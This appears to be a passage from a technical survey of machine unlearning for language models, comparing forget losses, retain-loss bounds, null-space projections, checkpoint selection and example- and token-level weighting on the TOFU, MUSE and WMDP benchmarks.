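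On the organisers' private data, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 out of 1 on the combined measure of forgetting and retention, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 50.9% to 27.5%, little better than guessing. Agrawal and Huang suspect they trained it for too long on a dataset twice the size of the public one. The smaller model came second in its category and kept 88% of its MMLU score, but that score started at only about 27%.

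In a shorter run on the public data, training the whole seven-billion-parameter model removed all the targeted answers but left only 34% of the retained ones. Training only layers 0 to 5 left 15% of the targeted answers and 95% of the retained ones. Restricting training to the MLPs in those layers kept MMLU at 47.7%, compared with 41.0% when attention could change too, but the model still gave 29% of the targeted answers. Agrawal and Huang didn't compare these layers with six others, so the better retention may come from training fewer layers.

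### When to use patching instead of gradient scores

Patching works best for discrete facts with short, known answers, such as a birthplace or the first digits of a phone number. The experimenter can write a matching prompt about another person, measure the logits of the two answers and check the top components directly. For a few dozen such facts, the compute required is manageable, and patching can separate stages of recall that a gradient score would combine. Guo and colleagues' results suggest using patching to find where the model looks up the fact, then testing the unlearned model with questions in a different format.

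The approach is much harder to apply to a novel, a style of writing or expertise in virology, where no single token is the answer and there is no obvious altered prompt. EAP-IG also needs both prompts to have the same number of tokens. Altered inputs can be hard to construct even for structured tasks. *CURE* (2026), which applies circuits to unlearning in recommendation systems, notes that building a suitable one from a user's history is not straightforward. In these cases, a gradient score can use the forget documents as they are.

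Patching results also apply only to the prompts used to obtain them, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, so components found with English sentence completions may not be the ones the model uses for a multiple-choice question or a question in French. Like the simpler gradient scores, the standard patching score is computed without the retain set, so an MLP used to recall everyone's phone number would score highly even when the goal is to unlearn only one person's number.

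## Choosing the forgetting loss and limiting the loss of utility

Attribution scores and patching are used to select the weights to change. The forget loss then determines how training changes them, and training also needs some limit to keep the damage to other abilities acceptable. The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of weights, as in Cha and colleagues' experiments with adapters.

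### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The simplest forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, it is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GA}}=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. Researchers call this method gradient ascent, because minimizing $\ell_{\mathrm{GA}}$ climbs the original loss. It has no lower bound. Cutting the probability from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers it by 2.3, and cutting it from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-11}$ lowers it by another 2.3, although no user would notice the second change.

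The gradient makes this worse. For a single token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$. When the model has memorized the token and $p$ is 0.99, the derivative is only 0.01, so forgetting starts slowly. Once $p$ has fallen to 0.01, the derivative is 0.99 and stays close to 1 from then on. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens that are already forgotten, whereas ordinary training slows down as it succeeds. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple linear classifier that each step can move the output by a constant amount, so the model drifts steadily from its starting point. In its experiment using gradient ascent to remove 5% of TOFU's authors, utility quickly dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish. Forget quality, TOFU's measure of closeness to the retrained reference,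 improved briefly and then dropped too.

Gradient difference adds the retain loss:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_f\mid x_f)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_r).$$

This slows the collapse, but the first term is still unbounded below. Whatever the value of $\lambda$, a large enough fall in the probability of the forgotten answers outweighs any fixed amount of damage to performance on the retain set. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B stopped producing text on forget-set prompts after unlearning with gradient difference.

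### Training the model to refuse

Preference optimization with refusals (PO) avoids the problem by giving the model something to say instead. In its simplest form it is ordinary training on a replacement answer $\tilde y$, such as "I don't know":

$$\ell_{\mathrm{PO}}=-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x).$$

This loss can't go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the model learns the refusal. But the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of the original answer. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the term that lowers that probability from their method. The model's replies then closely matched the replacement answers, with a word overlap of 0.87. But its extraction strength, the share of the original answer's ending that it still predicts word for word, was 0.83, compared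 with 0.96 before unlearning.

Another version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the refusal relative to the original answer. DPO explicitly lowers the probability of the original answer, but the model may also start refusing other questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, Entesari and colleagues found that DPO cut a language-model judge's score for retained answers from 9.6 to 5.3 out of 10. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that cautious unlearning can lead a model to make up an answer when no replacement is specified.

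### NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimization, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the half of DPO that lowers the original answer and drops the replacement:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

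$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the two models are the same, so the weight $w$ is 1. Once the answer is a thousand times less likely than it was, $w$ is 0.67 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.002 if $\beta$ is 1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Suppose that each step of gradient ascent lowers the answer's log-probability by 1, and that NPO's steps differ only by this weight. With $\beta=0.1$, gradient ascent lowers the log-probability by 1,000 after 1,000 steps and by 10,000 after 10,000, while NPO lowers it by about 53 and 76 after the same numbers of steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent in this sense. With a retain loss added, NPO gave reasonable results on TOFU when they unlearned half the data, while earlier methods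 struggled to unlearn a tenth.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trace NPO's main weakness to the comparison with the original model. Since $w$ starts at 1 for every example, an answer the model barely remembers gets as hard a push as one it knows by heart. Early in training the weighting also slows nothing. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and uses the average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the loss as

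$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\,\bar\ell-\gamma),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\gamma$ is a margin. The weight on the gradient of $\bar\ell$ is now $2\sigma(\beta\bar\ell+\gamma)$. With $\beta=2$ and no margin, an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.99, and one whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.2 gets 0.08. The effort goes to the memorized answers, and the division by length stops long answers from dominating. The danger is that the weight fades before the model has forgotten enough.

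### Representation misdirection

RMU, the successor to CUT, ignores the answer and acts on the activations $h$ of one layer:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\|^2+\lambda\,\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\theta_o}(x_r)\|^2 .$$

The vector $u$ is random with length 1, and $c$ sets the length of the target activation $cu$. The second term keeps activations on retained text close to those of the original model $\theta_o$. The gradient with respect to the forget-set activation is $2(h-cu)$, which shrinks to zero as the activation reaches its target. RMU needs only documents, so it suits tasks such as WMDP, where no list of questions and answers defines the content to forget. Its results depend heavily on the choice of layer and $c$. The later layers also receive inputs unlike those in training, so replies to forget-set prompts are often incoherent.

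### How the losses compare in practice

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested most of these losses in one framework, with five random seeds each. For TOFU, they removed 10% of the authors from Llama 3.2 1B, and for the MUSE book task, they removed the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B. All columns use a scale from 0 to 1.

| | TOFU utility | Probability of forgotten answers | Knowledge of the novels | Retained knowledge (fan wiki) |
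|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.303 | 0.687 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.303 | 0.574 |
| SimNPO | 0.597 | 0.842 | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| RMU | 0.572 | 0.106 | 0.210 | 0.598 |

RMU came closest to the retrained reference on TOFU. SimNPO caused almost no forgetting there but did well on the novels. With only two authors to remove, gradient ascent did not harm utility, which stayed at 0.596, and it lowered the probability of the forgotten answers to 0.477.

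Rankings like this depend on each method's settings. Entesari and colleagues and Ju and colleagues both removed 10% of TOFU's authors from Llama 3.1 8B, starting from models with nearly the same utility (0.628 and 0.626). Entesari and colleagues measured a utility of 0.652 after NPO, 0.657 after RMU and 0.626 after gradient difference, while Ju and colleagues measured 0.030, zero and zero. Ju and colleagues took their baselines' settings from the original papers or from a public toolkit, and these evidently didn't suit the task. A new method can look far better than NPO or RMU just because the settings used for them were unsuitable.

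### From a penalty to a bound on the retain loss

The usual way to protect utility is to add a penalty, $\lambda$ times the retain loss, to the forget loss. Some versions instead penalize any departure from the original model's predictions on retained text. In both cases, $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between forgetting and utility. With $\lambda=2$, an update that raises the retain loss by 0.1 still lowers the total loss if it lowers the forget loss by more than 0.2. The practitioner learns how much utility was lost only after the run, and the best $\lambda$ changes with the model and the forget set. Entesari and colleagues add that a trained model already has a low retain loss and only needs to keep it. A penalty keeps pushing that loss lower, which can overfit the model to the retain set and hinder forgetting.

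They replace the penalty with a bound:

$$\min_\theta \ell_f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_r(\theta)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=(1+\alpha)\,\ell_r(\theta_o).$$

If the original retain loss is 0.20 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the loss may rise to 0.22. Their method, primal-dual unlearning (PDU), turns $\lambda$ into a quantity that adjusts itself. After a warm-up with a fixed $\lambda$, it alternates between a gradient step on $\ell_f+\lambda(\ell_r-\varepsilon)$ and the update

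$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(\ell_r-\varepsilon)\big).$$

With $\eta_\lambda=10$ and $\lambda=1$, a retain loss of 0.32 raises $\lambda$ to 2. If the loss then falls to 0.17, $\lambda$ drops to 1.5. If the loss stays under the bound long enough, $\lambda$ reaches zero, and the retain loss has no effect on the weight updates until it exceeds the bound again.

For convex problems, this procedure finds the most forgetting possible within the bound. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, and PDU checks the bound on small batches, so training can exceed the bound.

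PDU also has its own forget loss, the squared difference between the largest logit and the average logit at each token of a forgotten answer. The loss is zero when all the logits are equal, which makes every token equally likely. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a difference of at most 10 before squaring guarantees that no token has a probability above 15%. Entesari and colleagues chose this loss over maximizing entropy, the standard measure of how evenly probability is spread, because entropy's gradient becomes tiny near an even distribution. The gradient of the squared difference also shrinks to zero there, but much more slowly.

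PDU was compared with untuned baselines, all with $\lambda=1$. The table shows utility and forgetting scores after unlearning 10% of TOFU's authors. Higher is better for both. The forgetting score combines the probability of the original answer, the word overlap between that answer and the model's output, and the answer's probability relative to wrong alternatives.

| Utility / forgetting | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
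|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.595 / 0.194 | 0.628 / 0.013 | 0.638 / 0.034 |
| Retrained reference | 0.590 / 0.691 | 0.649 / 0.693 | 0.642 / 0.670 |
| NPO | 0.475 / 0.672 | 0.652 / 0.739 | 0.543 / 0.744 |
| RMU | 0.570 / 0.689 | 0.657 / 0.900 | 0.633 / 0.630 |
| PDU | 0.602 / 0.740 | 0.725 / 0.960 | 0.602 / 0.933 |

PDU forgets the most on all three models and usually keeps the most utility. On the two larger models, it forgets far more than is needed to match the retrained reference, which is a drawback if the aim is to resemble a model that was never trained on the data. Its replies to forgotten questions were also less fluent.

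On MUSE's news articles, the bound did not prevent a loss of utility. With Llama-2-7B, word overlap on questions about retained articles fell from 0.555 to 0.397, lower than with any baseline. With the 13-billion-parameter version, plain gradient difference was slightly better than the bounded method at both forgetting and retaining. A bound on the loss over retained text does not directly limit errors on questions about that text.

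### When the bound fails

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that PDU's multiplier $\lambda$ tends to oscillate because it falls as fast as it rises. With a news forget set four times as large, or after a second unlearning request, PDU's combined score fell from 0.58 to nearly zero. Their method, BLADE, uses a multiplier that falls much more slowly than it rises. Its score on the news task started lower, at 0.54, but stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 through the same tests.

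BLADE's forget loss also stops by itself. For a token with predicted distribution $p$, entropy $H(p)$ and vocabulary size $V$, it is

$$\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p)\big).$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $\tau=0.5$, the gradient becomes exactly zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 358 tokens.

In tests on the Harry Potter task, each a single run, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues kept the bound and replaced BLADE's forget loss with others. The score for retained knowledge was 0.658 with BLADE's own loss, 0.060 with gradient ascent and zero with PDU's loss. With NPO it was 0.662, but the model still recited the novels almost perfectly. When they kept BLADE's own loss and removed the bound, the score fell to 0.092. A multiplier responds only after the retain loss has risen, so the forget loss has to do limited damage at each step.

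### A bound on forgetting instead

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, put the bound on the other side:

$$\min_\theta \ell_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_f(\theta)\ge\kappa .$$

Here $L_f$ is the ordinary training loss on the forget set, and $\kappa$ is the loss at which that set counts as forgotten. The multiplier grows while $L_f$ is below $\kappa$ and shrinks once $L_f$ exceeds $\kappa$. When the multiplier reaches zero, training uses only the retain loss, so even gradient ascent stops raising $L_f$.

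They tuned most of the methods they compared to forget 1% of the fictional authors in TOFU equally well, with a word overlap of at most 0.03 on forgotten questions, and then measured utility. Adding the multiplier to three other methods raised utility by 2.4 to 4.5 points out of 100. Their complete method reached 72.8, against 57.3 without the multiplier. Most of that gain came from questions about real authors, where it scored 71.4 with the multiplier and 41.4 without it. After unlearning on WMDP, the method scored 54.2% on MMLU, practically the same as BLUR's 54.0% at similar forgetting.

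Matching methods on forgetting makes the comparison fairer than most, but the target word overlap of 0.03 with the forgotten answers requires far more forgetting than retraining would produce. On the same task and model, the retrained reference model of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues has an overlap of 0.41, because many answers share ordinary words with their questions.

### Projecting the update

Projection changes the direction of each step so that it avoids harming the retain set. Suppose that a model has two weights, the gradient of the forget loss is $g_f=(2,1)$, and the gradient of the retain loss is $g_r=(-1,1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a plain descent step changes the weights by $(-0.2,-0.1)$. The forget loss falls by 0.5, but the retain loss rises by 0.1. Removing the part of $g_f$ that lies along $g_r$ gives

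$$g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r=(2,1)+\tfrac12(-1,1)=(1.5,1.5).$$

This vector is perpendicular to $g_r$, so to first order the retain loss stays the same. The forget loss still falls by 0.45, which is 90% of the original decrease. In general, the share that remains is $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.99, only 2% remains.

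A derivation in *GUARD* (2025) shows that projection and the hard bound are closely related. If one small step may raise the retain loss by at most a set amount, the best update subtracts a multiple of the retain gradient from the forgetting direction. When that amount is zero, the multiple is the one used in the projection here.

Projection along one gradient protects only the average retain loss. If a step makes one retained answer worse and another better by the same amount, the average doesn't change. Null-space methods protect each input separately. A weight matrix turns an input $h$ into $Wh$, so a change $\Delta W$ has no effect on that input if $\Delta W h=0$. If this holds for every retained input, the layer's outputs on the retain set stay the same. Real representations spread at least slightly in every direction, so practical methods protect only the main directions. AlphaEdit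 introduced the technique to knowledge editing in language models, and two unlearning papers from 2026 adapt it.

### A closed-form update in the null space

In their method, UUE, Wang and colleagues insert an extra matrix $U$, initially the identity, after the MLP in several middle layers and leave the rest of the model frozen. The method then takes four steps:

1. Run the retain set through the model and collect the MLP outputs as the columns of $H_R$. Keep the eigenvectors of $H_RH_R^{\top}$ with eigenvalues below a threshold $\gamma$, and let $N$ be the projection onto them.
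2. For each token in the forget set, find the shift in the MLP output that makes the original answer more likely.
3. Take the shifted outputs $A_F$ and use their opposites, $-A_F$, as targets.
4. Solve for the change to $U$ that moves the forget-set outputs $H_F$ towards these targets and acts only through $N$:

$$\Delta U=-(UH_F+A_F)H_F^{\top}N\,(H_FH_F^{\top}N+\lambda_1 I)^{-1}.$$

The constant $\lambda_1$ keeps the change small. The objective is a quadratic with a single minimum, so minimizing it can't diverge as gradient ascent does. With $\gamma=0.01$, the total change in the retained outputs is at most a tenth the size of the change to $U$. The projection also limits forgetting, because no permitted update can affect forget-set outputs that lie entirely in the protected directions.

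On Phi-1.5B, unlearning 1% of TOFU's authors cut word overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.953 to 0.318, below the retrained reference's 0.438, while overlap on retained questions fell only from 0.929 to 0.923. On Llama-2-7B, overlap on retained questions fell from 0.982 to 0.911. Replacing the projection $N$ with the identity clearly lowered utility. A looser threshold of 0.1 produced almost no extra forgetting and lowered utility from 0.520 to 0.504. Changing early layers instead of middle ones reduced overlap on retained questions to 0.672, while changing late layers left much of the targeted content in place.

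The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 64.5% to 37.0%, still well above guessing, and its MMLU score fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. Wang and colleagues name Wikitext as the retain set for this test, but their MMLU evaluation focused on subjects close to the hazardous ones, which Wikitext may represent poorly. On TOFU, some replies were broken sentences or invented book titles. Because the original weights are unchanged, anyone who has the model can remove the extra matrices and get the content back. *Nullify* (2026), which applies a similar constraint to activations without training, also leaves the weights intact.

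### Low-rank adapters in the null space

Ju and colleagues build the projection into a low-rank adapter:

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,A\,P^{\perp}.$$

$P^{\perp}$ removes the main retained directions from the input before the adapter acts on it. To find those directions, the method takes one vector per retained example and computes up to 128 main directions per matrix. It then protects enough of them to cover 90% of the variation that the computed directions capture together. The adapters have rank 64 and modify the attention projections in the last 16 layers. The loss combines training on a replacement answer that explains why the model should decline, gradient ascent on the original answer, and the retain loss.

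Removing 5% of TOFU's authors from Llama 3.1 8B reduced extraction strength from 0.957 to zero, and overlap on retained questions only from 0.980 to 0.963. On Zephyr-7B, biosecurity accuracy fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU fell from 57.7% to 56.5% and accuracy on related biology subjects from 64.9% to 63.9%. Cybersecurity accuracy fell from 44.7% to 27.7%, with MMLU at 57.5% and accuracy on related subjects down three points. These results are much better than those of Wang and colleagues, and they match CUT's with far less loss of related knowledge.

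Their tests of the separate parts suggest that the projection isn't the main reason:

| TOFU, 5% of authors | Overlap on retained questions | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.980 | 0.626 |
| Full method | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| Without the projection | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| Without the retain loss | 0.297 | 0.000 |

The projection adds a worthwhile six points of overlap, but the model collapses without the retain loss. The representations entering these matrices have 4,096 dimensions, so the projection protects at most 3% of the directions, and it estimates them from one token per example. Gradient ascent can still damage the model along all the others.

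### Choosing a checkpoint

The simplest way to limit the loss of utility is to save the model at regular intervals during unlearning and choose a checkpoint afterwards. The practitioner sets a utility floor, discards every checkpoint below it, and keeps the remaining one that has forgotten most. Suppose the original utility is 0.60 and the floor is 95% of that, or 0.57. Checkpoints after two, four and six passes have utilities of 0.59, 0.575 and 0.52, and give the answers to be forgotten probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.02. The practitioner keeps the checkpoint from four passes, because the one from six has forgotten more but falls below the floor.

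Choosing a checkpoint this way works with any loss and guarantees the minimum utility on the data used to check it. It matters most for gradient ascent, whose forget quality peaks only briefly, so a run with few checkpoints can miss every usable model. Adapter checkpoints take little storage, but each full checkpoint of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at 16-bit precision. The data used to choose the checkpoint must be separate from the data used for the final evaluation, or the checkpoint will look better than it is. If the model steadily loses utility as it forgets, no checkpoint will both forget well and remain useful.

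### Adding a mask

A mask restricts the update and leaves the loss unchanged, so it combines with all of these protections. It can also interfere with them, as the two-weight example shows. With $g_f=(2,1)$, $g_r=(-1,1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Step | Fall in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights free | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Second weight frozen | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| First weight frozen | 0.10 | −0.10 |
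| Projected, both weights free | 0.45 | 0 |
| Projected, then second weight frozen | 0.30 | +0.15 |

Freezing the second weight doubles the damage, because changing it partly offset the effect of changing the first. Freezing the first weight instead lets the step improve both losses. Changing fewer weights therefore does not guarantee that the model stays useful, even for a single small step. Over many steps, the remaining weights can also move further to reach the same level of forgetting.

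The last row shows that masking after projection undoes the protection, so the mask has to come first. With the second weight frozen, the gradients become $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, which point in opposite directions, so projection leaves no step. This is correct because no change to the first weight alone can lower one loss without raising the other.

Null-space methods require $\Delta W h=0$, which applies to each row of $\Delta W$ separately, so the condition still holds if a mask freezes whole rows, matrices or layers. MANSU, for example, restricts its projection to the layers it has selected. Masking scattered single weights can break the condition. If the retained input is $(1,-1)$, adding 0.1 to both weights in a row leaves the output unchanged, but adding it to only one changes the output by 0.1.

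With a penalty or a hard bound, the retain loss can repair damage only through the weights the mask leaves trainable. If there are too few, the multiplier keeps rising and the model stops forgetting. Checkpoints need no adjustment, but masks reach their best points after different numbers of steps, so they should be compared at the same utility floor rather than at the same step.

### Abilities missing from the retain set

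Every penalty, bound and projection here relies on the retain set to represent what the model should keep. If the set contains only English questions about invented authors, unlearning can ruin the model's French without raising the retain loss or changing the protected directions. Wang and colleagues tested this by gradually removing general text from their retain set. Utility held up at first and then declined, but the forgetting score hardly changed and so did not reveal the decline.

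A retain set very close to the forget set causes the opposite difficulty. In MUSE's news task, both sets are BBC articles, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.96 between their vocabularies on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the book task. Every method that avoided collapse scored lower on the news task than it did at its best elsewhere, probably because training a model to forget one article also disrupts what it has learned from similar ones.

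Checkpoint selection can cover more capabilities than the other protections because it needs only test scores, not gradients or stored representations. A practitioner can include tests of French, arithmetic or introductory virology in the utility floor even if none of these subjects was in the retain set.

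## Choosing which training examples and tokens to act on

The losses described so far weight forget examples equally or by how well the model still retains each one. They don't account for how much unlearning an example harms other abilities, and most don't account for which of its words contain the fact to remove. Attribution applied to the data can estimate both.

Picture the forget gradient as a table with a row for every token in the forget set and a column for every weight in the model. Weight attribution, as in WAGLE or GRIN, selects columns. Token attribution rescales single rows, and example attribution rescales all the rows of one example together. A single update can use all of them:

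$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\; m\odot\sum_i \omega_i\sum_t u_{i,t}\,\nabla \ell_{i,t}.$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the forget loss on token $t$ of example $i$, $\omega_i$ is the example's weight, $u_{i,t}$ is the token's weight and $m$ is the mask. Leaving out a token doesn't freeze any model weights, because the remaining tokens still update every trainable weight. Harmful examples can also still change any weights that the mask leaves trainable.

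The weight mask should be chosen before the training examples, because it can change which examples are harmful to unlearn. Suppose that the training loss on one forget example has the gradient $(3,-2)$ and the retain loss has the gradient $(1,1)$. Their dot product is 1, so raising the loss on this example also raises the retain loss. If the mask freezes the first weight, the dot product becomes −2, and unlearning the example lowers the retain loss. If the mask freezes the second weight instead, the dot product becomes 3, and the retain loss rises three times as fast as it does without a mask.

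### Weighting examples by their effect on retained data

The method in *GUARD* uses this dot product as its score. For forget example $i$, with training-loss gradient $g_i$, and the mean gradient $\bar g_r$ over the retain set,

$$a_i=\bar g_r\cdot g_i,\qquad \omega_i=n_f\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}},$$

where $n_f$ is the number of forget examples. A gradient-ascent step on example $i$ raises the retain loss by about $\eta a_i$, so the examples that do the most damage get the smallest weights. The weights average 1. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.03, controls how much they differ, and a very high temperature makes them all equal.

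Three examples with scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0 would get weights of 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00. A step with these weights would raise the retain loss by 0.013 times the learning rate, compared with 0.030 times with equal weights. But the first example gets only about a seventh of the third one's weight. If it is someone's medical record, that person's data may stay in the model even when the average over the forget set looks fine.

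The theory behind GUARD covers one step of gradient ascent. If the scores have mean $\kappa$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the retain loss after the step is lower than with equal weights by about

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{\tau-\kappa}.$$

A second theorem bounds the difference in forget loss between the two updates, and a third gives a condition under which GUARD does less damage per unit of forgetting. When all the examples have the same score, the weights are all 1 and GUARD has no advantage.

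These guarantees hold only if $\kappa$ is positive and every score is small compared with $\tau$, which keeps the weights close to 1. If the three scores were a tenth as large, the weights would be 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10, and the predicted damage would fall by only 7%. If fine-tuning had fully minimized the average loss over all the data, the forget and retain gradients would point in opposite directions and cancel out, making $\kappa$ negative. The theory therefore applies only to models whose training stopped before that point, as it usually does. The condition in the third theorem held in only 28% of 50 trials on TOFU, each with a different random sample of the retain set. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so GUARD can still work without it, but the evidence then has to come from experiments.

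The main experiments removed 10% of the authors in TOFU from Llama-2-7B. Gradient ascent alone reduced word overlap on retained questions to 0.18%. GUARD's weights raised that to 22.4%, which is still too low for the model to be useful. The weights helped more when combined with NPO and a retain loss. The table compares them with other ways of scoring the examples, and with RMU.

| Method | Overlap, retained questions | Overlap, forgotten questions |
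|---|---|---|
| NPO, equal weights | 78.5% | 35.2% |
| RMU | 84.5% | 33.5% |
| NPO, weighted by similarity of the text to the retain set | 81.5% | 34.2% |
| NPO, GUARD score divided by the length of the example's gradient | 84.3% | 33.9% |
| NPO, GUARD score corrected for examples with unusual leverage | 86.2% | 33.7% |
| NPO, GUARD | 89.3% | 33.8% |

GUARD kept almost 11 points more overlap than equal weighting and forgot slightly better. Another measure on the retained data, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, fell slightly from 49.8 to 48.3. On MUSE's news articles, GUARD raised NPO's score for retained knowledge from 37.2 to 50.0, compared with 55.2 before unlearning, and hardly changed the score for forgotten knowledge. The privacy leakage score, which should be near zero, rose from 93.0 to 98.2.

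Scoring added only 3.2 minutes to a first pass that took 32.3 minutes on four H100 GPUs, and later passes reuse the scores. However, the scores reflect the original model, so they may no longer hold after several passes of unlearning.

GUARD's score is also a rough estimate of influence. The standard influence function, which estimates how the retain loss would change if training had left out one example, is $\bar g_r^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$, where $H$ is the Hessian. GUARD drops $H^{-1}$. *GUARD* bounds the resulting error, but the bound is weak when curvature varies a lot between directions. If the highest curvature is 1,000 times the lowest, the error can reach 99.8% of the largest score possible given the gradients' lengths. The two gradient-based alternatives in the table drop the Hessian too, so their lower scores don't show whether curvature matters.

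The estimate still works with a poor retain set. When GPT-4 wrote a substitute set of questions about new invented authors, overlap on retained questions was 86.1%, still well above the 78.5% with equal weights. However, only the scoring used the substitute, while training with NPO's retain loss still used the real retain set.

### Acting on the words that carry the fact

GUARD gives every token of an example the same weight. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, look inside the example. Their method, TokenUnlearn, runs each forget example through the model twice, once as written and once with the nouns in the question masked. For each token of the answer, it combines two signals:

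$$\phi_i=0.7\,\bar\Delta_i+0.3\,\bar H_i,\qquad \Delta_i=\left|\log p(\text{token}_i\mid\text{full question})-\log p(\text{token}_i\mid\text{masked question})\right|.$$

$\Delta_i$ is large if the token depends on the masked nouns. $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position, which the method includes to catch facts the model has learned only weakly. Bars mark signals rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the answer.

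Suppose the question is "Who won the Harbour Prize, and when?" and the answer is "It was won by Solberg, who received it in 1987." Only the name and the date carry the content to remove. Treating each word as one token, and with invented probabilities, four of the ten words might score as follows:

| Word | Probability, full question | Probability, masked question | Shift $\Delta$ | Entropy $H$ | Score $\phi$ |
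|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solberg | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 | 0.5 | **0.75** |
| received | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 1987 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 0.9 | **0.43** |

Hard selection applies the forget loss only to the top 20% of tokens, here "Solberg" and "1987". Soft weighting gives every token a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_i/0.5}$. Because the scores $\phi_i$ lie between 0 and 1, no token can have more than 7.4 times the weight of another, so ordinary words still account for a large share of the update.

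The selection can also go wrong in this example. The method masks the question but leaves the earlier words of the answer visible. If the model can partly recover the year from the name "Solberg", the probability of "1987" might fall only to 0.40 when the question is masked. The score for "1987" would then drop to 0.21, and the method would choose "received" instead. Answers that repeat the question cause a similar error. If the answer began "The Harbour Prize was won by", masking the question would make "Harbour" hard to predict, so it would score highly even though the question already contains it. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that facts expressed through pronouns or implicit references may get less precise scores. The method also selects the top fifth of tokens whether a passage contains ten facts or none.

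The experiments tested the method on TOFU with four forget losses: gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives less weight to tokens the model has already forgotten. The table shows some of the results for removing 10% of TOFU's fictional authors. Each cell gives extraction strength on the retained answers, then on the forgotten answers, followed by utility.

| Model and loss | All tokens | Hard selection | Soft weighting |
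|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, gradient ascent | 0.196 / 0.143 / 0.326 | 0.285 / 0.126 / 0.353 | 0.281 / 0.137 / 0.346 |
| Llama-2-7B, NPO | 0.471 / 0.214 / 0.601 | 0.658 / 0.082 / 0.609 | 0.598 / 0.066 / 0.554 |
| Qwen3-8B, WGA | 0.576 / 0.107 / 0.582 | 0.686 / 0.072 / 0.605 | 0.657 / 0.115 / 0.601 |

Hard selection improved all three measures and forget quality in all 12 combinations of model and loss. Soft weighting was less reliable. It lowered utility with NPO on Llama-2-7B and left more of the answers that were meant to be forgotten with WGA on Qwen3-8B.

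The gains were smaller on WMDP, where the method masks noun phrases in the documents because they come without questions. With NPO on Qwen3-8B, hard selection lowered biosecurity accuracy from 42.6% to 40.8% and raised MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to 61.6%. Before unlearning, the model scored 75.9% on biosecurity and 66.3% on MMLU. Most of the benefit was in utility, and biosecurity accuracy remained far above guessing.

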